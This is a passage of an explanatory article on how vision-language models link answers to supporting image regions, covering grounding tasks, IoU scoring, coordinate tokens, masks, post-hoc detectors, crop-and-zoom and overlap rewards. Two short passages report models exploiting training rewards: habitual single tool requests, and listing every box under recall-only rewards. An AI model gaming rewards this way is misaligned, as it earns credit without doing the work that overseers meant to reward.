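# Linking Vision-Language Model Answers to Supporting Image Regions

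## What it means to link a statement to an image region

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text in reply. Some also mark the part of the image that their text refers to. For example, a photograph might show a boy in orange holding a blue umbrella and a woman in black holding a red one. If someone asks about the woman's umbrella, a model might answer "the woman in black holds a red umbrella" and add four numbers, which software uses to draw a rectangle around the woman and her umbrella. The scene comes from *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026), a paper on whether visual evidence pushes a model towards the answer that the evidence supports.

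The design of vision-language models does not guarantee that the box shown with an answer marks the reason for that answer, though most readers would assume it does. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the usual design. An encoder cuts the image into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A connector converts those lists into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the question, and the language model then produces the reply piece by piece. Many models produce the coordinates of a box the same way, as digits in the text, while other systems get the box from a separate program. An answer such as "red" and the coordinates of its box are therefore both predictions, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

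### The two ends of a link

The text linked to an image region may be a phrase such as "a red umbrella", a full sentence, or an answer several sentences long. Its length affects what the region must include. A phrase usually names a thing that can be outlined in the image. A sentence makes a claim, which can include a relation such as "holds" that has no outline of its own. The region for "the woman holds the umbrella" must therefore include the woman, the umbrella and the hand between them. For an answer that compares the two umbrellas, the region must include both people.

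The other end of the link is a region, which is a part of an image marked out by a box, a mask or an element of a page layout. Two opposite corners define a box. A mask lists the pixels that belong to the region, so it can follow the edge of a coat or a canopy. The natural units on a page of text are paragraphs, tables and figures. *DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about documents, uses prompts that require a model to return the box of the entire table when the evidence is part of a table. Some of the prompts also require an empty box when the model cannot find the answer.

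A region citation is an image region that a model gives as visual evidence for a phrase, a claim or an answer, whether or not the region supports it.

### Three tasks that produce links

In phrase grounding, the program receives a text and finds the region that each phrase refers to. For the umbrella sentence, it would return one box for "the woman in black" and another for "a red umbrella". The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) discusses this alongside a related task, referring expression comprehension, in which an expression picks out one object and the program returns a box around it. *CoT Referring* (2025) notes that phrase grounding datasets come mainly from collections of captions, with nouns matched to regions, while datasets for referring expression comprehension describe a single target. Many researchers call either task "visual grounding", and Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit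 use the term more broadly, for any localisation that follows a description or an instruction.

Phrase grounding assumes that the sentence is true of the image. Plummer, Wang and colleagues (2015) defined the task in *Flickr30k Entities* for captions that accurately describe the image. They also used their program to match photographs with captions that might not fit. One of the captions it ranked first mentioned a woman who was not in the picture, and the program placed her box on the man. A program that only looks for the best region will find one, so a box is weak evidence that the named thing is in the image.

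In grounded captioning, the model writes a description of the image and marks the region for each thing it names, so it can choose a wrong word as well as a wrong region. *GroundCap* (2025), a dataset of 52,016 images from 77 films, gives every object an identifier, so that two mentions of the same person in a description share one identifier.

Region-cited answering starts from a question. For systems that first retrieve documents and then answer from them, *VISA* (2024) defines the output as the answer, the identifier of the most relevant document, and a box around the content in that document that supports the answer. For a single photograph, the output is just the answer and the box. A grounded caption of the umbrella scene would mark the boy too, because he is part of the scene it describes, whereas an answer about the woman's umbrella should leave him out. Choosing a region for an answer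 therefore requires judging relevance, which neither of the other tasks requires.

The literature is not always clear about whether the chosen region is the one a model used to reach its answer or the one that contains relevant evidence. Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2022), in *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People*, want a service to return "the region in the image used to arrive at the answer", but in the next sentence they call the task "locating the relevant visual evidence". Their dataset, VizWiz-VQA-Grounding, records only relevance. Annotators saw a photograph with a question and its answer already written above it, and clicked a polygon around the part that would lead to that answer. The 9,998 outlines therefore show where people find the evidence, but not what any model used.

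### Flickr30k Entities and the measure of overlap

Plummer and colleagues built the dataset that made phrase grounding a standard test. They started from Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 photographs, mostly of people and animals, with five captions each (158,915 in all). Software picked out the noun phrases. Crowd workers then judged whether pairs of phrases from different captions of the same photograph referred to the same person or thing, and the team used these judgements to assemble 244,035 groups of phrases. Next, workers decided whether each phrase needed a box, drew the boxes one at a time, checked whether each new box fitted tightly, and checked whether any were missing. This produced 275,775 boxes. The team estimated the error rate at below 1% for the phrases and below 1% for the groups, which still leaves an error of some kind in around 8% of the images.

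About a fifth of the groups (20.9%) have no box. "The park" may refer to the whole scene. "The camera", in a caption about people posing for it, is outside the picture, and "a trick" is not an object. A phrase can therefore be true of a photograph without referring to anything a box could mark, which limits any system that links text to regions.

To score a predicted region against a reference region, researchers mostly use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

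$$\mathrm{IoU}(P, G) = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Here $P$ is the predicted region and $G$ is the reference region. The value is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions do not overlap. For two boxes, IoU can be computed from the corner coordinates alone, because the combined area is the sum of the two areas minus the overlap (*VerifIoU*, 2024). Suppose the reference box runs from (100,100) to (300,300) and the predicted box from (150,150) to (350,350). Each has an area of 200 × 200 = 40,000. They overlap in the square from (150,150) to (300,300), with an area of 150 × 150 = 22,500, so their combined area is 40,000 + 40,000 − 22,500 = 57,500. The IoU is 22,500 / 57,500, or about 0.39.

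That prediction fails under the threshold used by Plummer and colleagues, who counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. *Continual Object Detection* (2022), a review of methods for finding objects in images, gives 0.5 as a common threshold. Boxes of this size pass with a diagonal shift of up to 36 units and fail at 37. The score also depends on the formula. VizWiz-VQA-Grounding also uses the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and the same pair of boxes gets 0.56 on it.

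A predicted box can also pass the 0.5 IoU threshold while leaving out the part that matters most. Suppose the reference box for the woman with her umbrella is 200 units wide and 300 high, with the umbrella in the top third. A prediction that covers exactly the lower two thirds has an IoU of 40,000 / 60,000, or 0.67, so it passes even though it leaves out the umbrella.

Such scores are easier to interpret alongside a simple baseline and a measure of human agreement. The best program that Plummer and colleagues built put its first-choice box in the right place for 50.89% of phrases, but choosing the largest candidate region regardless of the phrase was correct for 24%. People also sometimes disagree about where a region ends. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IoU between annotators was only 0.50 in ViDoRe V3, an earlier document dataset whose annotators drew boxes freely.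 This is one reason its benchmark takes boxes from software that divides each page into standard elements.

### Heat maps are a different kind of object

Papers sometimes use "grounding" for both a box that a model outputs around a red umbrella and a heat map that highlights the umbrella. The two look similar, but the box is a region citation, which is part of the model's output and can be wrong in the way a sentence can. A heat map is a researcher's measurement of the model, so an error in it is a measurement error rather than a false claim by the model. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), a widely used method, the researcher picks an output, such as the score for one class of object, and computes how strongly that score responds to each feature map inside the network. Combining the maps according to these responses gives a coarse heat map over the image.

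Linking a statement to an image region can easily go wrong. Many newer maps of which regions support a statement come from attention weights, which determine how much each position in the network draws on every other. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026) warns that such maps may reflect how the network routes information internally rather than the visual evidence that drives its output, and that the layers and attention heads to read must be chosen separately for each model. It instead measures how sensitive the model's uncertainty about the next word is to each part of the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) sets a stricter standard for ranking image parts, under which removing the highest-scoring parts should make the model's original response less likely faster than removing others would.

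Boxes and maps can disagree for the same model. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) scores their agreement. A phrase-grounding program draws boxes around the objects that a reasoning step mentions, and the score is the average attention inside those boxes relative to the highest value anywhere in the image. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) made maps without using the network's internals. They cut each photograph into segments, hid many combinations of them, and credited the segments whose presence kept the answer close to the original. On the validation photographs of VizWiz-VQA-Grounding, the boxes that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave on request had a mean IoU of 0.33 with the human outlines, while the maps for the same model had a mean IoU of 0.43.

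The evidence is too weak to conclude that the model's behaviour is better grounded than the boxes it gives, because the segments came from another program. When the authors changed that program and its settings, the score for a second model, Gemma3-4B, rose from 0.30 to 0.45. They say they cannot attribute the low scores to the models.

### Four questions about one box

The rectangle linked to the umbrella answer can be assessed for four properties. Localisation means that the named thing is in the region. Support means that what is visible there gives good reason to accept the claim. Dependence means that the answer would have been different without the region. Usefulness to a reader means that a person can use the region to check the answer. Having one of these properties does not imply having another.

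A box can localise an object perfectly without supporting the claim made about it. Suppose a model claims that the woman in black is holding a red umbrella and draws its box tightly around the red canopy. An IoU test would give the box a full score for the phrase "a red umbrella", but the box doesn't support the claim because it shows neither the woman's coat nor her hand.

A wider box that covers the woman, her hand and the umbrella gives a viewer good reason to accept the sentence, but the model may not have needed that region to answer. If the question offered a choice between blue and red, the model could have ruled out blue because the boy's umbrella elsewhere in the picture is blue, or it may tend to answer "red" for umbrellas. In either case, the answer would still be "red" if the box were blacked out and the question asked again. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy,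 2026) makes the same distinction for models that answer questions about videos, where a citation can be relevant and checkable even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

A model can depend on a region that doesn't help the reader check its answer. If the woman is far off and only about thirty pixels tall, the model can detect enough red to answer correctly and would fail without those pixels, but a reader looking at a phone screen sees a rectangle around a smudge. The questions in VizWiz-VQA-Grounding come from people with visual impairments who took the photographs themselves. Chen and colleagues hope that a service could magnify the marked region for people with low vision, but a person with no sight cannot compare any box with the answer.

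A no to one question also does not settle the later ones. Suppose the user asks about the boy's umbrella, and the model looks at the wrong person, answers "red" and cites the woman. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* points out that a correct reading of her umbrella does not support "red" for his. But the answer did depend on the region, since the model would not have said "red" without it. The citation is also useful to a sighted reader, who looks for a boy in orange, finds a woman in black inside the box, and knows that the answer needs a second look.

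## How models produce the links

A model can link a sentence such as "the woman in black holds a red umbrella" to a box in the image in several ways. The box may be a series of numbers in the model's own text, the outline of a mask, a choice from a list of candidate regions, the output of a separate detector, or the edge of a crop that the model requested while working out its answer. The boxes look the same on a screen, but the methods differ in what their training rewards and in whether the region existed when the model wrote its answer. The second difference limits what a reader can infer from the box.

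### Coordinates written into the text

A language model can write a box if its vocabulary includes positions. *Kosmos-2* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides each 224 × 224 pixel image into a grid of 32 × 32 bins, each 7 pixels on a side. Each bin has its own location token, which the model can write like a word. The grid adds 1,024 tokens to the vocabulary, but a box needs only two, for its top-left and bottom-right corners.

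The markup resembles a web link, with a phrase as the link text and the location tokens as the address. In one of the paper's examples, tokens 44 and 863 follow the word "It". If the numbering runs row by row from zero at the top left, token 44 is the thirteenth bin of the second row and token 863 is the last bin of the twenty-seventh. Software draws a box with opposite corners at the centre pixels of these bins, (87, 10) and (220, 185).

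The grid is coarse. In a photograph 2,240 pixels wide, one bin covers 70 pixels, so the edge of a box can be about 35 pixels off even when the model picks the right bin. A distant person 30 pixels tall could fit inside a single bin.

To train the model, Peng and colleagues needed far more boxes than people had drawn. They built a dataset called GrIT from captioned web images, without human annotators:

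1. A language-processing program, spaCy, picks out the noun phrases in a caption, such as "a dog", "a field" and "flowers" in "a dog in a field of flowers". The pipeline drops abstract nouns such as "time" and "freedom".
2. GLIP, a program that finds objects from text descriptions, proposes a box for each phrase. The pipeline removes boxes that overlap heavily with others, keeps those with a confidence above 0.65, and discards the image if none remain.
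3. spaCy's analysis of the grammar extends "a dog" to "a dog in a field of flowers". The longer phrase inherits the box of "a dog", and the pipeline drops the shorter phrases inside it.

The resulting dataset covers about 91 million images and 137 million boxes, roughly 500 times as many boxes as Flickr30k Entities. But the last step creates a mismatch, because the phrase mentions a field while its box contains only the dog. A model trained on such pairs learns localisation, which here means marking the main noun of a phrase. It doesn't practise marking everything a reader would need to check the relation that the phrase describes.

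Without training on Flickr30k Entities, Kosmos-2 placed its first box correctly for 78.7% of the phrases in the test set. It scored 61.65% on RefCOCOg, a set of longer expressions that each pick out one object. Both scores use the 0.5 IoU threshold and count a malformed sequence of tokens as a miss.

Current models use a finer scale. Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives coordinates from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the image. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this scale makes boxes more robust to changes in image resolution and shape. On the photograph 2,240 pixels wide, each step is about 2 pixels. Some developers still add dedicated tokens for coordinates. *GroundAnything* (2026) and *GroundingPI* (2026) each have one token for every value from 0 to 999, and *GroundingPI* uses four of them for a box and two for a point.

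Other models write the numbers as ordinary digits. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report some evidence in favour of digits, though they know of no thorough comparison. They suggest that a language model has already learned something about numerical order from its text training, but must learn the meaning of new location tokens from scratch. A drawback of digits is that the "3" in a coordinate is the same token as the "3" in "3 umbrellas".

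Software can place a box correctly only if it reads the coordinates in the order the model wrote them. *WADE* (2026), a benchmark on floating waste, calls for a list in JSON, a common data format, with the vertical coordinate first. Many other systems put the horizontal coordinate first. Suppose a model writes [600, 200, 800, 900] for a tall, narrow box with the horizontal coordinate first, and the software assumes the opposite order. The software will draw a wide, flat box that has an IoU of only 0.17 with the intended one. The reader would then see a box that misses most of the woman, even though the model located her correctly.

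### What next-token training rewards

Models that write coordinates usually learn to do so in the same way that they learn to write words. Training shows the model an image, a question and a reference response with the boxes included, and adjusts the model to make each token of that response more likely. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) applies this loss to reasoning that contains boxes. In slightly simplified notation:

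$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image}, \text{question})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reference response, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

The loss depends only on the probability of the reference token, so it doesn't account for how close the other likely tokens are to the correct value. Suppose the left edge of the reference box is at 300 and each coordinate is a single token. Two models both give 300 a probability of 60%, but the first puts the remaining 40% on 301 and the second puts it on 900. Both have the same loss at that position, although the second model will sometimes draw a box whose left edge is far from the correct position.

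A model receives a penalty if it lists correct boxes in a different order from the reference, so developers fix the order in advance. *WADE* sorts objects from top to bottom, and *GroundAnything* sorts boxes by their left edge.

Next-token training also teaches a model to reproduce the tendencies of the people or programs that drew the reference boxes. Peng and colleagues used GLIP to draw theirs. The Qwen team combined public datasets with automatically labelled images. For those images, an earlier Qwen model proposed objects, then worked with a detector called Grounding DINO to draw boxes around them. The team filtered out low-confidence boxes, but labelling mistakes with high confidence scores can pass such a filter and become training targets.

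The loss falls when the model predicts the correct answer, such as "red", and when it predicts the correct box coordinates, but nothing in the loss links the box to the answer. A model can do well on both by using the whole image to predict the word and a separate skill to predict the box.

### A mask for each phrase

*GLaMM* (Rasheed, Maaz and colleagues, 2023) connects a language model to a decoder that draws masks, which gives exact outlines instead of boxes. The language model writes a caption, puts markers around each phrase that names something in the image, and adds a special segmentation token after the phrase. This token only triggers the decoder and contains no coordinates.

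The decoder needs to know which object to outline, and it gets this from the language model's internal state. By the time the model reaches the segmentation token after "a red umbrella", it has computed a list of numbers that reflects the image and the words so far. A small projection layer converts that list into a form the decoder can use. Meanwhile a second image encoder processes the original picture. This encoder comes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program for outlining objects. The decoder combines the two inputs and labels every pixel as inside or outside the mask:

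$$M = \mathcal{P}\big(g(l_{seg}), \mathcal{V}(x)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image, $\mathcal{V}$ is the second encoder, $l_{seg}$ is the list of numbers at the segmentation token, $g$ is the projection layer and $\mathcal{P}$ is the decoder. A caption that mentions both umbrellas contains the same segmentation token twice, so the difference between the two masks has to come from $l_{seg}$.

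Rasheed and colleagues trained the system with the usual next-token loss on the text and two losses on the mask, one comparing it with a reference mask pixel by pixel and the other based on the Dice score. Unlike the loss on written coordinates, the mask losses depend on how close the prediction is, so a mask that misses the tip of the umbrella has a lower loss than one on the wrong person. The researchers kept both image encoders fixed, trained the projection layers and the decoder in full, and adjusted the language model more lightly.

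Most of the training masks came from an automated pipeline that labelled 810 million regions in 11 million images and kept an object only if at least two other detectors had found it. Requiring several detectors to agree should remove many stray boxes, but it does not help when the detectors have the same weakness. Rasheed and colleagues then refined the model on a smaller collection, which they made by using GPT-4 to rework human-annotated datasets, including Flickr30k Entities.

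The mask goes to the user and does not return to the language model. If the decoder outlines a blue umbrella for the words "a red umbrella", the model cannot use the mask to detect the mismatch and revise the caption.

### Choosing a region instead of writing numbers

Hodemon, Chaouch and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens*, argue that a written coordinate such as "300" is just text, with no learned connection to the features the encoder extracted at that position. They call this missing connection the "semantic-spatial gap". Because of it, a model can write a well-formed box that contains nothing relevant. One remedy is to let the model point to parts of the image already in its input.

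In older systems of this kind, a detector first proposes a set of regions, and the model picks one by writing the placeholder token attached to it. The model can't pick a region that the detector missed. If the detector recognizes only a fixed list of categories that doesn't include umbrellas, no token will point to the umbrella.

A related method, Set-of-Marks, works with models that have never learned to write boxes. A segmentation program divides the picture into regions and prints a letter, number or other mark on each. The model answers by naming a mark. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit point out that the result depends heavily on how well the model reads the marks.

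Hodemon and colleagues removed the need for a detector. Their model, Composer, receives an image as 256 visual tokens, each describing one part of the image. They added 256 proxy tokens to the vocabulary and put one before each visual token in the input. To mark an umbrella, the model lists the proxy tokens for the parts of the image that the umbrella covers. Training still uses the next-token loss, first on captions and referring expressions and then on 163,000 reasoning chains with a marked region at each step.

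To test the idea, they trained a second model with the same architecture and training budget that wrote its boxes as text. The two models' answers were about equally accurate. Proxy tokens raised the average IoU from 55.2 to 57.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the share of regions with an IoU of at least 0.5 from 63.1% to 64.7%. The main result is at a much stricter threshold of 0.95, where the share rose from 6.4% to 15.4%. This gain is harder to interpret because a model that works in 256 cells can only draw boxes whose edges follow the grid, and near-perfect matches become much easier if the reference boxes follow the same grid.

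Localisation therefore improved modestly at ordinary thresholds, but the answers did not improve. If the answers had depended on the regions, more accurate regions might have led to better answers, although a gain of 2.7 points may be too small to have that effect.

The word "faithful" in the paper's title refers to accurate regions and consistent reasoning steps, not to a test of whether the answer depended on the region. The paper reports that Composer answered correctly in 76.08% of cases when it followed the reference sequence of steps, and it interprets the strong association between correct steps and correct answers as a sign that the steps drive the answer. A simpler possible explanation is that a hard question can cause a model to get both the steps and the answer wrong. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change a step and see whether the answer changed.

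### A detector that runs after the answer

A system can also identify the supporting region last, which is called post-hoc grounding. This works with any model that can explain its answer in words. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) uses it for a task in which a program decides whether a photograph supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undecided ("neutral").

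Two vision-language models judge the statement, each with several prompts, which yields twelve candidate verdicts with a written justification for each. A small classifier then picks the final verdict from the pattern of votes and confidence scores. Only after that does the system look for a region:

1. It takes the candidates that agree with the final verdict and selects the justification of the one most confident in it.
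2. A language model extracts a short phrase from that justification that names something visible.
3. Grounding DINO searches the image for the phrase and returns up to three boxes. The verdict stays as it was.

If the verdict is that the photograph contradicts the statement, the phrase names what the photograph shows instead. For the statement "A skater is being photographed", the justification was that the person in mid-air was on a bicycle, and the extracted phrase was "person on bicycle". A neutral verdict gets no box, because its justification concerns what the photograph leaves open, and no region shows that. For instance, the umbrella photograph would not show whether the woman had borrowed her umbrella, and a box around the umbrella would wrongly suggest that it did.

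The boxes are usually well placed. Vethiappan and colleagues compared them with the human annotations in Flickr30k Entities for 5,000 statements. The extracted phrase matched an annotated phrase in 82.1% of cases, and the top box passed the 0.5 IoU threshold in 83.7% of those, so about 69% of the whole sample had a confirmed box. They note that the scores are only an approximation, because the annotations mark the things named in captions and not the evidence for a verdict.

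The classifier in this system produces a verdict from votes, scores and a few counts, such as the length of the statement. Its input does not include the image, the statement itself or the justifications. After the classifier produces the verdict, the system finds a justification that fits it, and then a box that fits the justification. The box may well be good evidence for the verdict, and a reader can use it to check the verdict, but neither the box nor the justification shows how the system reached that verdict.

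### Returning the region as a new image

In the remaining design, the model receives the region back as input. A crop-and-zoom model starts on a question, outputs the coordinates of an area to inspect, and pauses. Software crops that area from the image, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation. The model then continues with both the full image and the crop, and may output coordinates for another crop before it answers.

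Enlarging part of an image spreads it across more of the squares that the encoder processes. A woman thirty pixels tall spans about two 16-pixel squares, but about fifteen once software has enlarged her eightfold. If the system had shrunk a large photograph to fit the model, cropping from the original also recovers detail lost in the shrinking.

Some methods return the region to the model in another form. *CURV* (2026), which deals with charts, includes a version that draws a red rectangle on the full image at each reasoning step, so the surroundings stay visible. *TVI-CoT* (2026) feeds the selected visual features directly back into the language model rather than returning an image.

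The Qwen team trained its models to work with images this way in two rounds. First, it used about 10,000 simple examples to train an earlier model to request an image operation, interpret the result and answer. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces complete responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the second round, the team used the resulting model to generate about 120,000 longer examples and repeated the procedure on Qwen3-VL.

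Each response could earn three rewards. The first was for a correct final answer. The second came from a separate model that judged whether the response had interpreted the tool results correctly and reasoned coherently from them. The third depended on how the number of tool requests compared with a target set in advance based on the question's difficulty. The team added the third reward because early models had drifted towards making a single request on every question, which was enough to earn the other two. A request for a crop can therefore be a habit that training has reinforced, so it is weak evidence that the model needed to look closer.

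### Rewards for overlap

None of the Qwen team's three rewards measures whether a requested region matches a reference box. In *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in earlier reinforcement learning for models that locate regions before answering. Those methods rewarded the final answer but not the choice of regions, so a model that cited the wrong person but correctly answered "red" received the full reward.

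Their own method, TreeVGR, adds a reward for overlap. The model writes its boxes in the course of its reasoning, before the answer, and receives no crop in return. Its total reward is a sum:

$$R = R_{acc} + R_{format} + R_{IoU}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the response has the required layout. The third lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the model's boxes match the reference boxes:

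$$R_{IoU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\max_i \mathrm{IoU}(\hat{b}_i, b_k) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k \mathrm{IoU}(\hat{b}_i, b_k)\right)$$

There are $M$ reference boxes $b_k$ and $N$ predicted boxes $\hat{b}_i$. The left-hand sum is a form of recall that finds the best-fitting prediction for each reference box and averages the results. With recall alone, the model learned to list every box it could, since extra boxes were not penalized and one of them might fit. The right-hand sum is a form of precision that compares each prediction with the reference boxes.

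Suppose a question compares the two umbrellas, so there are two reference boxes. A model that returns exactly those two boxes gets an overlap reward of 1. If it adds six boxes that overlap neither reference box, recall stays at 1 but precision falls to 2/8, and the reward drops to 0.625.

Overlap rewards fix one weakness of the next-token loss by giving a box that is slightly off nearly as much reward as a perfect one. They also seem to improve localisation. TreeVGR's boxes had a mean IoU of 44.0 out of 100 on TreeBench, the same team's set of 405 difficult questions about small objects. DeepEyes, a crop-and-zoom model trained without a reward for its regions, scored 30.0. TreeVGR answered 50.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 37.0% for the model it started from. This gain cannot be credited to the overlap reward alone, because the training also included supervised examples and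 rewards for correct answers.

The benefit may also vary with the task. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with one for matching the right image evidence. It reports that points suit counting, while boxes gain most from the evidence reward on questions about spatial relations.

The reward scores the layout, answer and boxes separately, so it doesn't measure any connection between them. If the layout is correct, a right answer with completely wrong boxes scores 2, and so does a wrong answer with perfect boxes. A right answer with perfect boxes scores the maximum of 3, even if the model would have given the same answer without the boxes. The reference boxes mark the objects a question is about, so the model earns reward for finding those objects but nothing extra for marking a region that lets a reader verify the claim.

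### Whether the region came before the answer

When a separate detector draws the box after the answer is complete, as in the system of Vethiappan and colleagues, the box cannot have influenced the answer, although the pixels inside it might have. For example, a model could say "red" because it processed the woman's umbrella, and a detector could later put a box around the same umbrella. The box would then mark the region the answer depended on, but only by coincidence, since the detector had no access to what the model had used.

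The same limit applies within a single text. A language model writes from left to right, so each token can depend only on earlier ones. Kosmos-2's link-like markup puts the phrase before its location tokens, so the words "a red umbrella" are fixed before the model writes where the umbrella is. GLaMM's segmentation token also follows its phrase. In a caption, a link can still affect later text. Once Kosmos-2 has written a box for "It", that box is part of the context it uses to predict "a campfire".

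Developers can also ask for the region before the answer. The training prompt in *iVGR* (2026) requires the model to reason before it answers and to give coordinates for every object it refers to in the reasoning. TreeVGR follows the same order. A box written during the reasoning could influence the answer, because its coordinates are in the model's input when it predicts the answer. But the input also includes the entire image and the question, and the model may base its answer on those alone.

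A returned crop is more likely to influence the answer than a box's four coordinates, because it gives the model new visual input. But the model can still ignore the crop and rely on the full image or on learned associations about umbrellas. A transcript with a request, a crop and a correct answer looks the same whether or not the model used the crop, so researchers have to alter the crop to find out.

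## Scoring what a caption says together with where it points

Researchers often score a grounded captioning model's words and boxes separately. Suppose a model correctly writes "a woman holds a red umbrella" but puts the boxes for both the woman and the umbrella on a boy in orange. Its text score is perfect. On the next photograph, it draws a tight box around a red umbrella but labels it a kite, which gets a perfect score on any overlap measure that ignores labels. A model that alternated between these two mistakes would get half its words and half its boxes right, but it would never put a correct box on a correctly named object. A model that got every second caption and its boxes right, and the rest wrong, would have the same averages.

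Zhou, Kalantidis and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Video Description*, found that models with similar text scores can differ greatly in where they point. They trained nine versions of a model that describes short video clips, most of them with some extra training on annotated boxes. On CIDEr, a text score that compares short word sequences with those in reference captions, all nine versions scored between 44.6 and 47.5. Their scores for locating the objects they named correctly ranged from 1.13% to 24.1%. Captions could also name the wrong object. In one photograph, a version trained on boxes mistook the back of a chair for a laptop and mentioned a laptop in its caption.

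### Objects that are both named and placed correctly

To score words and regions together, Zhou and colleagues needed one region for every object word in a caption. As their model generates each word, it assigns attention weights to candidate regions from a detector instead of writing a box, and the region with the highest weight counts as its choice. The published scores therefore measure attention, but the same formulas work for boxes that a model writes itself.

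The formulas use five counts:

- $A$ is the number of object words in the generated captions.
- $B$ is the number of object words in the reference captions.
- $C$ is the number of generated object words that match the reference.
- $D$ is the number of reference object words that the generated captions match.
- $E$ is the number of matching words whose region also has an IoU above 0.5 with the reference box.

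The score $F1_{all}$ combines precision and recall over all object words, while $F1_{loc}$ covers only the correctly named ones:

$$\text{Precision}_{all} = \frac{E}{A}, \quad \text{Recall}_{all} = \frac{E}{B}, \qquad \text{Precision}_{loc} = \frac{E}{C}, \quad \text{Recall}_{loc} = \frac{E}{D}$$

In both cases, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, or $2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose a caption names a woman, a red umbrella and a dog, while the reference marks a woman, a red umbrella and a bench. The woman's box is well placed. The umbrella's box is the shifted one from the earlier example, whose IoU with the reference is 0.39. There is no dog in the picture. Then $A$ and $B$ are both 3, $C$ and $D$ are both 2, and $E$ is 1. Precision and recall over all objects are both 1/3, so $F1_{all}$ is 1/3. Only one of the two correctly named objects is well placed, so $F1_{loc}$ is 1/2.

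The invented dog and the missing bench have no effect on $F1_{loc}$. Zhou and colleagues added this score because annotators are unlikely to box everything in a scene, so a word that matches nothing in the reference may still name something in the image.

The example pools all the objects, but the published scores are averages of per-class scores, with a zero for any object class the model never names. If this photograph were the whole test set, the classes would be woman, umbrella and bench. The woman would score 1, the umbrella 0 because its box is bad, and the bench 0 because the caption leaves it out. $F1_{loc}$ would then be 1/3 instead of 1/2. So $F1_{loc}$, which is meant to isolate placement, also falls when a model has a small vocabulary.

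ActivityNet-Entities, the video dataset that Zhou and colleagues built, has 432 object classes, and a word needs only 50 occurrences to become a class. *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision* (2019) reports that its own model and the baseline generated only about 45% of the annotated object words in the validation photographs of Flickr30k Entities. The missing words put much of the possible $F1_{all}$ score out of reach, however accurate the boxes were. Missing words also help to explain why the best version that Zhou and colleagues trained had an $F1_{all}$ of only 7.1% on their validation videos.

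### Captions with a mask for each phrase

Rasheed and colleagues, who built GLaMM, wanted to score whole descriptions in which every phrase has its own mask. They call the task grounded conversation generation, and test it on 5,000 images with five measures. Four of them score the words and the masks separately:

- METEOR matches the words of a caption with those of a reference caption, and gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of the same word.
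- CIDEr gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the dataset, so stock phrases earn little.
- AP50 is the average precision of the masks, where a mask is correct if it reaches an IoU of 0.5 with a reference mask. Rasheed and colleagues use a version that ignores what the mask is supposed to show.
- Mean IoU measures how closely the masks fit.

The fifth measure, mask recall, joins the two sides. A program first pairs predicted masks with reference masks, one to one. It keeps the pairs with an IoU above 0.5, and then compares the two phrases in each pair using BERT, a language model that can measure how similar two texts are. A pair counts if this similarity is also above 0.5:

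$$\text{Mask recall} = \frac{\text{pairs with IoU} > 0.5 \text{ and text similarity} > 0.5}{\text{number of reference masks}}$$

With boxes in place of masks, the example caption scores 1/3, because only the woman passes both tests. The invented dog doesn't lower the score, since the denominator counts only reference masks, and ten more invented objects wouldn't lower it either. AP50 does penalize invented objects to some extent, because unmatched masks lower precision, but it would also penalize a mask on a real object missing from the reference.

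In the 2023 results, the ranking of systems depends heavily on the measure. BuboGPT had the best METEOR score on the test images, at 17.1, but by far the worst CIDEr score, at 3.5. GLaMM scored 15.8 on METEOR and 43.5 on CIDEr. Kosmos-2 tied with GLaMM on METEOR, but its mask recall was 29.0%, compared with GLaMM's 40.8%. The comparison favours GLaMM, which had trained on data made for this task, while Rasheed and colleagues used BuboGPT and Kosmos-2 as released. GLaMM also looks much better on mean IoU, at 65.6%, than on mask recall, which implies that about three in five reference masks had no predicted mask that matched them in both location and wording.

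### RadFact and whole sentences

Matching objects or short phrases leaves out much of a sentence's meaning. For example, a chest X-ray report might state that fluid around the left lung has increased since the last visit. The side and the change matter as much as the fluid, but an object score would measure neither.

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents RadFact, a measure for such reports, and a model, also called MAIRA-2, that drafts them. The model reads the current X-ray and, if available, a side view, an earlier X-ray and the earlier report. It writes one sentence per finding and adds boxes to abnormal findings that have a definite location. The box coordinates are tokens on a 100 × 100 grid, with separate tokens for horizontal and vertical positions.

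RadFact compares a generated report with a radiologist's report in four steps:

1. A language model splits any free-text report into sentences that each contain at most one finding.
2. A second language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, receives one generated sentence and the whole reference report. It decides whether the sentence follows from the reference, a relation called entailment, and lists the reference sentences that serve as evidence.
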